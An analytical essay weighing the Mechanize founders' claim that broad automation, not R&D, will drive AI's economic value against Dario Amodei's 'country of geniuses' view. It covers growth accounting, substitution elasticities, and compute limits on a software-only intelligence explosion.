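# The Mechanize founders' critique of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

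## Two pictures of how AI transforms the economy

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for a kind of AI he expects within years: millions of copies of one model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, running in parallel on a company's computers. He hopes much of the benefit will come through faster science. Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, think the phrase puts the emphasis in the wrong place. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from broad automation, meaning AI that does ordinary work of every kind, at a desk or with machines. In 2025 they founded a company, Mechanize, based on this view. Both sides expect AI to transform the economy, but they disagree about how it will do so and what will happen first.

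### Amodei's country of geniuses

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what the world might look like if AI goes well. Amodei dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" and instead describes "powerful AI", a model with several defining properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can complete tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. The definition is not limited to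 research, since a system with these abilities could do both a bookkeeper's job and a biologist's.

Amodei focused on five areas, chosen for how far AI could directly improve the quality of human life: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His list of uses for AI also included robotics, manufacturing and energy, but he left them aside.

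Amodei's best-known claim is that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few scientists tend to make these discoveries, often on small budgets and often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and that with enough of it the rate of such discoveries could rise at least tenfold. He doubts it could rise a hundredfold, because experiments on cells and animals can only go so fast and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Amodei, a former biologist, presents these claims as educated guesses.

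He also gives more room to obstacles than the slogan suggests. An air force needs planes and pilots, he writes, and hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. Economists call such inputs complementary: each limits what more of the other can achieve. Amodei wants to know which inputs stand to intelligence as planes stand to pilots, and he names five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware arrives at their own pace
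- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories are plentiful and accelerator measurements few
- the unpredictability of chaotic systems
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these, for instance through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He mentions that hardware is slow to build but does not list the stock of factories, machines and supply chains separately, an omission that is close to the center of the dispute.

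Dario Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about biology, because economies involve so many human constraints. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of technologies whose development AI has sped up.

Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI's risks published on 26 January 2026, where he used the phrase as a security warning. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to judge the situation as a national security adviser would. Fortune (2026) led its report with his answer, that this might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Economic disruption is one of five dangers he discusses, and his treatment of it bears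 on whether the critics describe his view accurately.

### The critics and their interests

The critique appears in three sources from spring 2025. Erdil and Barnett wrote *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter in about March, and Barnett posted a link to it on the forum LessWrong on 22 April. Erdil and Besiroglu defended the position for about three hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode of 17 April. On the same day, all three signed the announcement of Mechanize, which explicitly contrasts ordinary labor with "geniuses in a data center" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), an article about the hostile reception of the launch.

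Mechanize's three founders stand to gain if they are right, and also if AI developers merely believe them. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems can learn to do jobs. The founders measure its market by what workers earn, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett advise AI laboratories that agents for routine office work will be more profitable than models built to assist researchers. Laboratories that took this advice would need the kind of product Mechanize sells. Patel has invested in the company and disclosed this with the episode, though he spent much of the interview arguing the other side. Amodei has an interest too, because he runs a company that sells AI, so the speakers' credentials do little to settle the disagreement.

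### The general automation explosion

Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw power grew enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, people moved into cities, and each change made the others more useful. He likewise expects smart AI systems to be one part of a broader set of changes.

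Behind the analogy is a standard piece of growth accounting. Output per worker can rise because workers have more equipment, buildings and software, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise with the same equipment, and that remainder goes under the name of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same staff has deepened its capital. If the staff learn to waste less dough with the old oven, TFP has gone up. The simplest textbook formula is

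Y = A × K^α × L^β

where Y is output, K capital, L labor and A stands for TFP. The exponents α and β are output elasticities: the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Erdil puts the figure for labor at about 0.6, so 10% more labor with nothing else changed gives roughly 6% more output.

The critics' case depends on A covering more than science. Explicit R&D, the work that firms and governments record and pay for as research and development, is only one source of TFP. Others include better management, learning on the job, and the spread of methods already in use elsewhere. So Erdil and Barnett can hold both that new technology is essential to long-run growth and that explicit R&D accounts for a minor share of it.

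The line between R&D and other work is blurry, though. Patel said that if AIs took over the jobs of process engineers at the chipmaker TSMC and found ways to raise the yield of good chips, he would call that R&D. Erdil answered that labor, capital and productivity all have to grow together, whatever the label. That is a reasonable reply about growth, but it doesn't settle what counts as R&D. A broad definition would attribute to research a good deal of the value that the critics attribute to other work, which would favor Amodei's view.

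Broad automation increases several terms in the formula at once. AI workers add to L directly. The larger output pays for more capital, including the computers that run more AI workers, and a larger economy also becomes more productive faster through learning by doing. Capital alone cannot sustain this growth, because machines accumulate faster than people to use them. Once output can buy labor as well as machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Erdil sees this as the main difference from China's boom, in which capital grew massively but the labor force did not.

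Erdil and Barnett draw the sequence out in four steps, in the Epoch AI essay:

1. AI systems become able to do more tasks year by year, mainly because developers build more computing infrastructure and less because of purely intellectual research.
2. Businesses put them to work across the economy on a widening range of jobs, and in the end growth accelerates greatly.
3. Before AI brings explosive progress in growth, medicine or technology, several waves of automation have already remade labor markets and changed what the public thinks of AI.
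4. At every moment, even once AI can meaningfully speed up science, most of the acceleration comes from automating work outside R&D.

They call this the "general automation explosion." Amodei could easily accept the second step. The third reverses his order of events, which matters politically because voters would experience mass automation well before any miracle cures. The fourth is the boldest because it applies to all times and to medicine as well as output.

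The critics estimate that an AI that could do all R&D, and did nothing else, would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Besiroglu calls R&D necessary but not sufficient, and Erdil complained to Patel that people misunderstand them as saying it does not matter. Erdil agreed that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do much more for growth than a million average people. The critics expect AI to outperform people eventually at nearly all economically valuable work. They also expect explosive growth, which in the podcast meant more than 30% a year, once AI can flexibly replace human labor. Few economists would go that far. But the critics deny that a datacenter full of brilliant reasoners could produce such growth without the rest of the economy growing around it. Besiroglu's objection to the "geniuses" picture was that the geniuses would run short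 of capital.

### Whether the critics read Amodei fairly

Erdil and Barnett treat Amodei as one of three industry leaders who expect AI to transform the economy mainly through R&D. The other two are Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. Hassabis spoke of curing all diseases and solving energy. Altman compared AI to the transistor but expected AI's effect on science to "surpass everything else". They write that Amodei never clearly argues that high growth would come from broad deployment, rather than from faster R&D and perhaps better economic governance.

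The Mechanize founders describe Amodei's 2024 passage on growth almost exactly. He splits his 20% between AI-assisted economic decisions and the spread of AI-accelerated technology, the two channels they name. They are less careful in filing his chapter on poverty under "economics R&D", since much of it concerns getting medicines to people and persuading governments to adopt better policies. They also omit his last chapter, where he writes that AI will in the long run become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the present economic order will stop making sense. That is broad automation, although he gives no growth rate for it and expects it some time after the country of geniuses arrives. Until then, he expects people to keep their jobs by doing what AI does relatively badly, especially physical work.

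A more basic objection is that the three executives were never trying to divide credit between research and other work. Amodei asked where AI could most improve lives, and a cure for cancer is worth far more to patients than it adds to measured output. His 2024 essay therefore shouldn't be used as a rival estimate of economic value. The objection is weaker for Altman, who did rank science above everything else. It also doesn't answer the fourth step of Erdil and Barnett's argument, that medical progress too will come mainly from automation outside the laboratory. Here they do contradict Amodei on the question he asked. But their evidence is mostly about output and productivity, and they would need more specific evidence to show that hospitals, supply chains and instrument factories matter more to the next advance like CRISPR than the people who think of it.

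Amodei's 2026 essay narrows the gap. The view that he thinks only about laboratory research was already incomplete in 2025 and is now out of date. He expects faster growth from manufacturing, supply chains and finance as well as from science, and he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He stands by his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also says that his first essay suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year, without mentioning that it limited this figure to developing countries.

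The two sides still disagree, however, about order and speed. Amodei suspects that powerful AI, technically able to do most or all jobs, is much less than five years away, and that slow adoption by businesses will only delay its effects. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work alone.

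## What growth statistics and the history of technology show

Erdil and Barnett argue that research explains a minor share of growth, based on a short calculation using US statistics for 1988 to 2022. The result depends heavily on how one divides the credit for gains to which research, investment and ordinary work all contributed.

### The sum

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year over the period. TFP grew by about 0.8% a year, and capital deepening accounted for around half of labor productivity growth. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett ask how much of this growth came from explicit R&D. For privately funded research, they use an official estimate of 0.2 percentage points a year. For public research, they use *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), in which Fieldhouse and Mertens tracked productivity for years after major changes in the research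 budgets of five federal agencies. Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed about a quarter of business-sector TFP growth since the Second World War to government-funded research. A quarter of the 0.8% annual TFP growth is another 0.2 points. Private and public research together account for 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about 20% of labor productivity growth.

Erdil and Barnett check this against US spending. If capital deepening accounts for half of productivity growth and private R&D for a tenth, and if returns to both diminish equally fast, the US should invest about five times as much in capital as in private R&D. Actual spending fits that ratio, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital and $1 trillion to private R&D.

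They base their view of the future on output elasticities. They think labor's elasticity, 0.6, is probably about five times that of R&D, which would put R&D's at about 0.12. They add that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in an influential 2020 paper, assumed that research drives all TFP growth, and that even those estimates imply an R&D elasticity of only about 0.3. For example, doubling labor while everything else stays fixed would multiply output by 2^0.6, a rise of 52%. Doubling only R&D would multiply it by 2^0.12, a rise of 9%, or 23% with the Bloom figure.

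Erdil and Barnett give no derivation for the factor of five, and other estimates suggest it is too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) discusses a study of 16 advanced economies that found elasticities of 0.17 for public research and 0.13 for business research. These add up to 0.30, the same as the Bloom figure, without assuming that research explains everything. The bureau was wary of relying on one study for public research, but Fieldhouse and Mertens, in a December 2025 revision, estimate about 0.11 for government R&D alone. An elasticity of 0.12 for all R&D therefore looks low, and 23% is probably the better number to compare with labor's 52%.

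The comparison also doubles two inputs of very different sizes. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. Suppose the first AI workers amount to 5% of the labor force. They would raise output by about 3% in ordinary jobs, but in research they would double the staff and raise output by about 9%, or 23%. So even on the critics' own figures, the first AI workers would add more in research.

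This somewhat overstates the benefit of adding researchers, because the R&D elasticity covers laboratory equipment as well as people. Research is also slow to raise productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens found clear gains only 8 to 15 years after a budget change. The firm that does the research keeps only part of the gain, which is one of Erdil and Barnett's reasons for expecting companies to deploy AI elsewhere. Returns also fall as more workers move into research. With these elasticities, output peaks when about a sixth of all labor works in R&D, or a third with the Bloom figure. Both sides could accept that result, since the first AI workers would go into research but most would go into other work.

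### Who gets the credit

The official 0.2 points for private research cover only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* says the direct returns must be added to get the total effect. The accounts record those returns under capital, and the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts them at 0.1 points a year for 1987 to 2024. Including them raises research's contribution to 0.5 points, about 26% of labor productivity growth.

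This also weakens the spending check. Firms set their research budgets by the returns they expect to keep, which exclude the 0.2 points, so the match with the five-to-one spending ratio may be luck.

The 0.2 figure also rests partly on an assumption. In 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said it multiplied the growth in the stock of private research by an assumed return of 30%, which it chose after reviewing many studies. An assumed return of 45% would raise the figure to 0.3.

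The figure for public research may instead be too high. Fieldhouse and Mertens have since lowered their estimate from a quarter of TFP growth to a fifth. Their estimate is also an average over the whole postwar period, so it may not fit a period that starts in 1988. Government research added about 0.55 points a year between 1947 and 1969, according to ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector* (2023), a think tank's summary of the original paper.

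Induced investment makes a bigger difference than any of these. Growth accounting credits a new machine to capital even when nobody would have bought it without a new technology. The bureau's 2012 note acknowledges this, saying that growth accounting "looks at only proximate influences". A standard correction assumes that in the long run capital grows in step with output. If capital's elasticity is 0.4, growth in output per worker is then

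g = a + 0.4g, so g = a / 0.6

where a is TFP growth. The 0.4 points from R&D become 0.67, or about 35% of labor productivity growth. Counting the direct returns as well takes the share a little above 40%.

The same correction also raises labor's estimated effect on output, though. If capital grows with output, doubling labor eventually doubles output, while doubling R&D raises it by 41% even on the Bloom figure. Counting induced investment changes how much past growth is credited to research, but labor still has the larger effect.

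Some research never enters the R&D statistics. The bureau estimates the private R&D stock from surveys of American firms' spending, so the unexplained half of TFP includes the effects of foreign discoveries that Americans use and of small firms' tinkering that nobody records as R&D. Erdil and Barnett respond to the objection that the data understate research by arguing that TFP varies across places and times for too many other reasons for research to explain most of it. Their argument is persuasive about gaps between countries, where bad management and slow adoption plainly matter, but less so about growth in the leading economy, which has fewer foreign methods left to copy.

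The claim that most growth has come from something other than explicit R&D is probably correct. But if R&D's share could be 35 or 40%, Erdil and Barnett aren't justified in calling it "comparatively small potatoes".

AI workers would add hours of work, but labor productivity is output per hour, so it leaves out growth that comes simply from more hours. The historical 20%, however one corrects it, therefore can't show what a large, sudden increase in labor would do. Only the elasticity of 0.6 bears on that, and economists estimate it from an economy in which labor and capital change slowly.

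### When some inputs become nearly unlimited

AI might multiply some kinds of work a thousandfold while others barely change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model this case. They treat the economy as a set of complementary tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so that the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", cap output. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

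(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of GDP, so automating it perfectly would add 2% to output if σ were 0.5, and less at 0.3. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, Jones and Tonetti get a gain of 18%. The answer is very sensitive to σ: at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

The Mechanize founders' objection to the country of geniuses concerns something close to an economy with unlimited desk work and no additional physical labor. But the model predicts similarly small gains from the early stages of broad automation, because the tasks people still do hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use it to project two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend.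 If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that growth speeds up only after automation has reached the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti's history gives some support to both sides. They estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023 if the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950, which favors the case for broad automation. But in their account the gain comes from giving tasks to machines that improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, and in the forward-looking model new ideas drive that improvement. The model also can't be used to rank research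 against other work, because a single process automates both. The measurements are uncertain too, because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks had become automated and when. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in the private business sector would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. It assumes that innovation improves all tasks together, although firms have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. It has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment and who could relieve the main drag on growth, the slow increase in human labor. This last omission matters most here because digital workers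 are central to the Mechanize founders' argument. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Jones and Tonetti describe their own numbers as preliminary.

### Light bulbs, scanners and penicillin

The Mechanize founders also argue from the history of particular inventions. Patel asked them why, if technology is the big difference between today and 1750, AIs wouldn't simply invent what people would otherwise have invented by 2050. Besiroglu answered that invention happens alongside production rather than before it. Nobody 20 years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel. Panels got better as firms made more of them, learned from production and bought better materials from other industries. Erdil gave the example of the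 light bulb, which rests on the simple idea that a hot wire glows. Edison still had to test a great many filaments to find one that lasted and gave off enough light for its heat. American homes in 1880 also had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and lines before anyone could use the bulb.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, extend this argument to medicine, a field Amodei knows well. They argue that the main barrier to better medicine is that "our global economy is too small". They write that no amount of medical research in 1925 could have produced an MRI scanner. The magnet needs liquid helium, which had no reliable supply network until the middle of the century. Detecting the faint signals takes sensitive radio electronics, which were crude until the 1940s, and turning them into images takes computers that became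 affordable only in the 1970s. Their other main example is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but which remained largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made mass fermentation possible. The engineers borrowed methods from the production of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Barnett and his co-founders expect that repairing cells at the molecular level or regrowing tissue will likewise require materials and manufacturing that don't exist yet.

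These cases are good evidence that an idea alone isn't enough to benefit the world, but weaker evidence about explicit R&D. The official US definition of experimental development, which Fieldhouse and Mertens quote, includes systematic work to produce or improve products and processes. Edison's filament tests fit it easily, and so would much of the work of scaling up penicillin. MRI relied on helium liquefaction, radio electronics and computers, which came from outside medicine but partly from research in other fields. The MRI case therefore shows that medical research alone wasn't enough, but leaves open whether research in general mattered less than ordinary labor.

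The founders also chose their own cases, and so did Amodei, whose example of the long-overlooked CRISPR supports the other explanation. To compare the two, a historian would need a list of inventions chosen without regard to which explanation they support, with a record of what delayed each invention. Even then, it would be hard to divide the credit for an invention like penicillin, which needed both the discovery and the fermentation tanks.

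### Is good reasoning scarce?

Besiroglu told Patel that the world isn't "totally bottlenecked" by a lack of good reasoning. In *You Better Mechanize*, a review of the podcast, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it absurd to deny that reasoning is a huge bottleneck. He accepts that there are other bottlenecks but argues that better reasoning eases them too, because someone has to work out how to upgrade a supply chain or win customers for a new product. He also asks why societies spend so much on education if reasoning is not worth much.

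Mowshowitz is right that better planning gets more out of a given stock of factories, but his argument doesn't show how much more. The elasticity of substitution measures the limit at any given moment, and we can't estimate it from an argument about education. He also blames bad reasoning for an economic crisis in the spring of 2025. Plenty of people who could reason well about the economy were available at the time, so the shortage may have been of decision-makers willing to listen to them, and a datacenter full of geniuses could face the same problem.

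*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models how best to allocate scarce geniuses across questions. In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, while geniuses create new knowledge, which gets harder the further it is from what is known. While geniuses are scarce, they are mostly best used at the boundaries of a field rather than in the gaps between known answers. Once AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may displace routine workers completely. On this model, the country of geniuses ends up doing ordinary knowledge work as well, so it begins to resemble the Mechanize founders' picture of broad automation, at least for desk jobs.

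### What output leaves out

The discussion so far measures value by output, which is a poor measure of what a cure is worth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, points out that debates about AI focus much more on jobs and output than on possible gains in health. Giving health more weight doesn't settle who would produce those gains. Much of the extra value would come from the people or AIs who build the supporting industries if the founders are right about MRI scanners, but from researchers if the next advance is more like CRISPR. The welfare objection makes the medical cases more important, but they are also the cases with the least evidence.

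Governments may also care less about total output than about their position relative to rivals. Automated research on chips, cyber operations or weapons could shift that position while barely affecting growth statistics, and competition could push states to use AI in these areas before consumers see much benefit. Productivity data are a poor measure of this kind of value. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that military research raises business productivity within 15 years, but governments fund it for other reasons. The founders' argument about bottlenecks still applies, since a country that designs a better missile or chip also needs a plant to make it. But gaining a lead over rivals may take far less than an economy-wide boom.

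## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

Growth statistics describe research done by people, but AI research could differ because its product can do more AI research. If AI systems improved their own software fast enough on existing chips, a laboratory might go from human-level AI to something far more capable before most businesses had automated much. Research would then come before broad automation, the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett expect. They call this self-improvement loop a software-only singularity and think it is unlikely.

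### How the loop would work

The loop runs as follows:

1. A company develops AI that can do its researchers' jobs, and runs many copies on its chips.
2. The copies find better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones.
3. The enlarged workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have gone.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. This calculation assumes that effort is the only input. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If r is below 1, the doublings get slower. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster until software reaches a physical limit. A review of the evidence, *What if automating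 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling would take 89% as long as the one before, and at 1.9, 72%.

In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett concede that, by their own earlier estimates, a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were all that mattered. Believers in the loop rely on the same work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The two sides disagree about what research needs besides researcher effort.

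AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from April 2025, depends on AI speeding up AI research. In the forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that an AI would outdo the best human programmers in March 2027. They estimated a median of about one year from then to AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, with no increase in training compute. They divided this progress into three stages, which they estimated would take people working alone about 4, 19 and 95 years. They estimated that AI would shorten those times by speeding up software research 5 times at the start, 25 times once it matched the best human researchers, and 250 times at the next level. Their 80% range for the end point runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

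Some forecasts centered on research allow for a growing supply of chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year while AI's total cognitive labor grows more than 500 times faster than humanity's, so research will accelerate sharply once the two are of similar size. They count on more chips as well as better software. But more chips require factories, power stations and paying customers, and the more a forecast depends on these, the closer it gets to the Mechanize founders' account.

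### The case for a shortage of experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses experimental compute. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results.

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that experimental compute and software efficiency in AI have both grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, faster than in other kinds of software. Besiroglu told Patel that the two also grow at similar rates in traditional software, about 30% a year. He also said that important advances tend to come from laboratories with many chips rather than from universities, and that many of these advances were ways of using chips better. One of his examples was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which made better use of chips working in parallel.

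Matching growth rates in researchers and chips are weak evidence that the two are complementary, since growing investment in AI paid for both at once. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that when two inputs are complementary, either one can be the bottleneck, so a well-run laboratory can beat a richer one. He is right, but comparing laboratories therefore provides little evidence of how strong the complementarity is.

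The critics also point out that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without an explosion in scientific progress. One would expect this if the tasks still left to people limited overall progress. This history is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does all of a researcher's tasks, and Erdil and Barnett concede that it doesn't directly show how research effort combines with experiments.

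In his essay of 26 April 2025, Erdil added that many software advances only work at large scale, so researchers may also run out of useful ideas if the supply of chips stops growing. He called his arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, AI software progress would be ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

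### What an elasticity of 0.7 would mean

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research effort and experiments. As an illustration they borrowed a figure of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing. The standard formula for combining two such inputs, with equal weights, is

pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

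Here C is experimental compute, R is research effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Today's pace and both inputs are set at 1. Keeping C at 1 and raising R gives these speeds of software progress:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
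| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute is 0.7, no number of AI researchers, however brilliant, could make software improve more than five times as fast as today. The elasticity matters much less early on. Ten times the research effort would make software improve 2.4 times as fast at 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast at 1, a difference that would be very hard to detect in practice.

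A cap on the pace of progress does not limit the total. If software efficiency normally improves by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, one year at five times the normal pace would make software 243 to 1,024 times as efficient. But no laboratory could hold that pace for long, because ideas get harder to find. Using the same r as before, rising difficulty would cancel a fivefold boost once software had become 5^r times as efficient, which is about 7 times for an r of 1.2 and 21 times for 1.9. After that, progress would continue more slowly than today. This roughly fits Erdil and Barnett's statement, given without a derivation, that at 0.7 the loop would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude" of improvement.

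### What researchers expect from fewer chips

The same formula can be applied to a cut in compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and equal weights, a researcher who kept only a thirtieth of the compute should make about a tenth of the usual progress. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers about such a cut, and that they expected to make a third of their normal progress. That would suggest compute is much easier to replace than the critics assume.

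Patel's account doesn't match the written one. A moment later he described the result differently, as a tenth of the compute reducing progress by a third. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the polls asked about a tenth of the compute. Six AI safety researchers answered on Slack. Their median was 60% of normal speed, their answers ranged from 20% to 100%, and nobody in the written account answered a third. Because these people probably needed less compute than researchers at the leading companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute.

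The corrected figures are still well above the formula's, which are 24% for a tenth of the compute and 10% for a thirtieth. Erdil replied that a single researcher who loses chips still benefits from the discoveries of everyone who kept theirs. Research would slow more if the whole industry lost chips, and nobody has run that experiment. This is a good reason to discount the answers, which are also weak evidence because they came from only six people on Slack.

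Even at face value, the answers are stronger evidence against the equal weights than against the elasticity of 0.7. If compute has a weight of a little under 0.3, an elasticity of 0.7 gives 40% of the normal pace with a tenth of the compute and 21% with a thirtieth, almost exactly Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers. But that weight also raises the ceiling from 5 times the normal pace to about 19. Equal weights with an elasticity of about 1.6 would also produce the 40%, but would remove the ceiling. So the critics' conclusion depends on the weights, which they never discussed, as well as on the elasticity they borrowed.

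### Whether experiments can get cheaper

Tom Davidson replied to the critics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while the loop would multiply research effort many thousands of times. They count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, before firms can reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful, whereas AI researchers who think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in weeks.

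Davidson's most important point is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The formula above then no longer applies, because it holds one input fixed while both are growing.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better software doesn't allow more of those. Davidson replied that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is strong evidence against the extreme view that nothing can replace them, but it doesn't show that laboratories could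 keep learning from ever smaller experiments while AI changed radically.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI itself. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that could easily replace one with the other should have bought far more chips per employee. The companies did buy far more raw compute per employee, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. At that value, compute does not cap the pace of research. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments at the scale of each company's largest models, which had become more expensive relative to wages, the estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from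 zero, the value at which additional researchers add nothing without additional experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies spent on research. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Still, the gap between 2.58 and zero shows that the result depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

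Later theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experimental compute to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them and adds another limit, the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this requirement as small, assuming that 5% of a leading company's compute in 2027 could run 200,000 AI researchers.

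Davidson thought the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1, so that a shortage of compute might stop the loop late but probably not early. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. At the usual rate, software would need eight to ten years to contribute that much, so the acceleration in his forecast is about as large as the one Erdil gave a 10% chance, though Davidson's would last longer and had no deadline. Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure the two sides disagreed about the outcome.

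### Faster researchers and better chips

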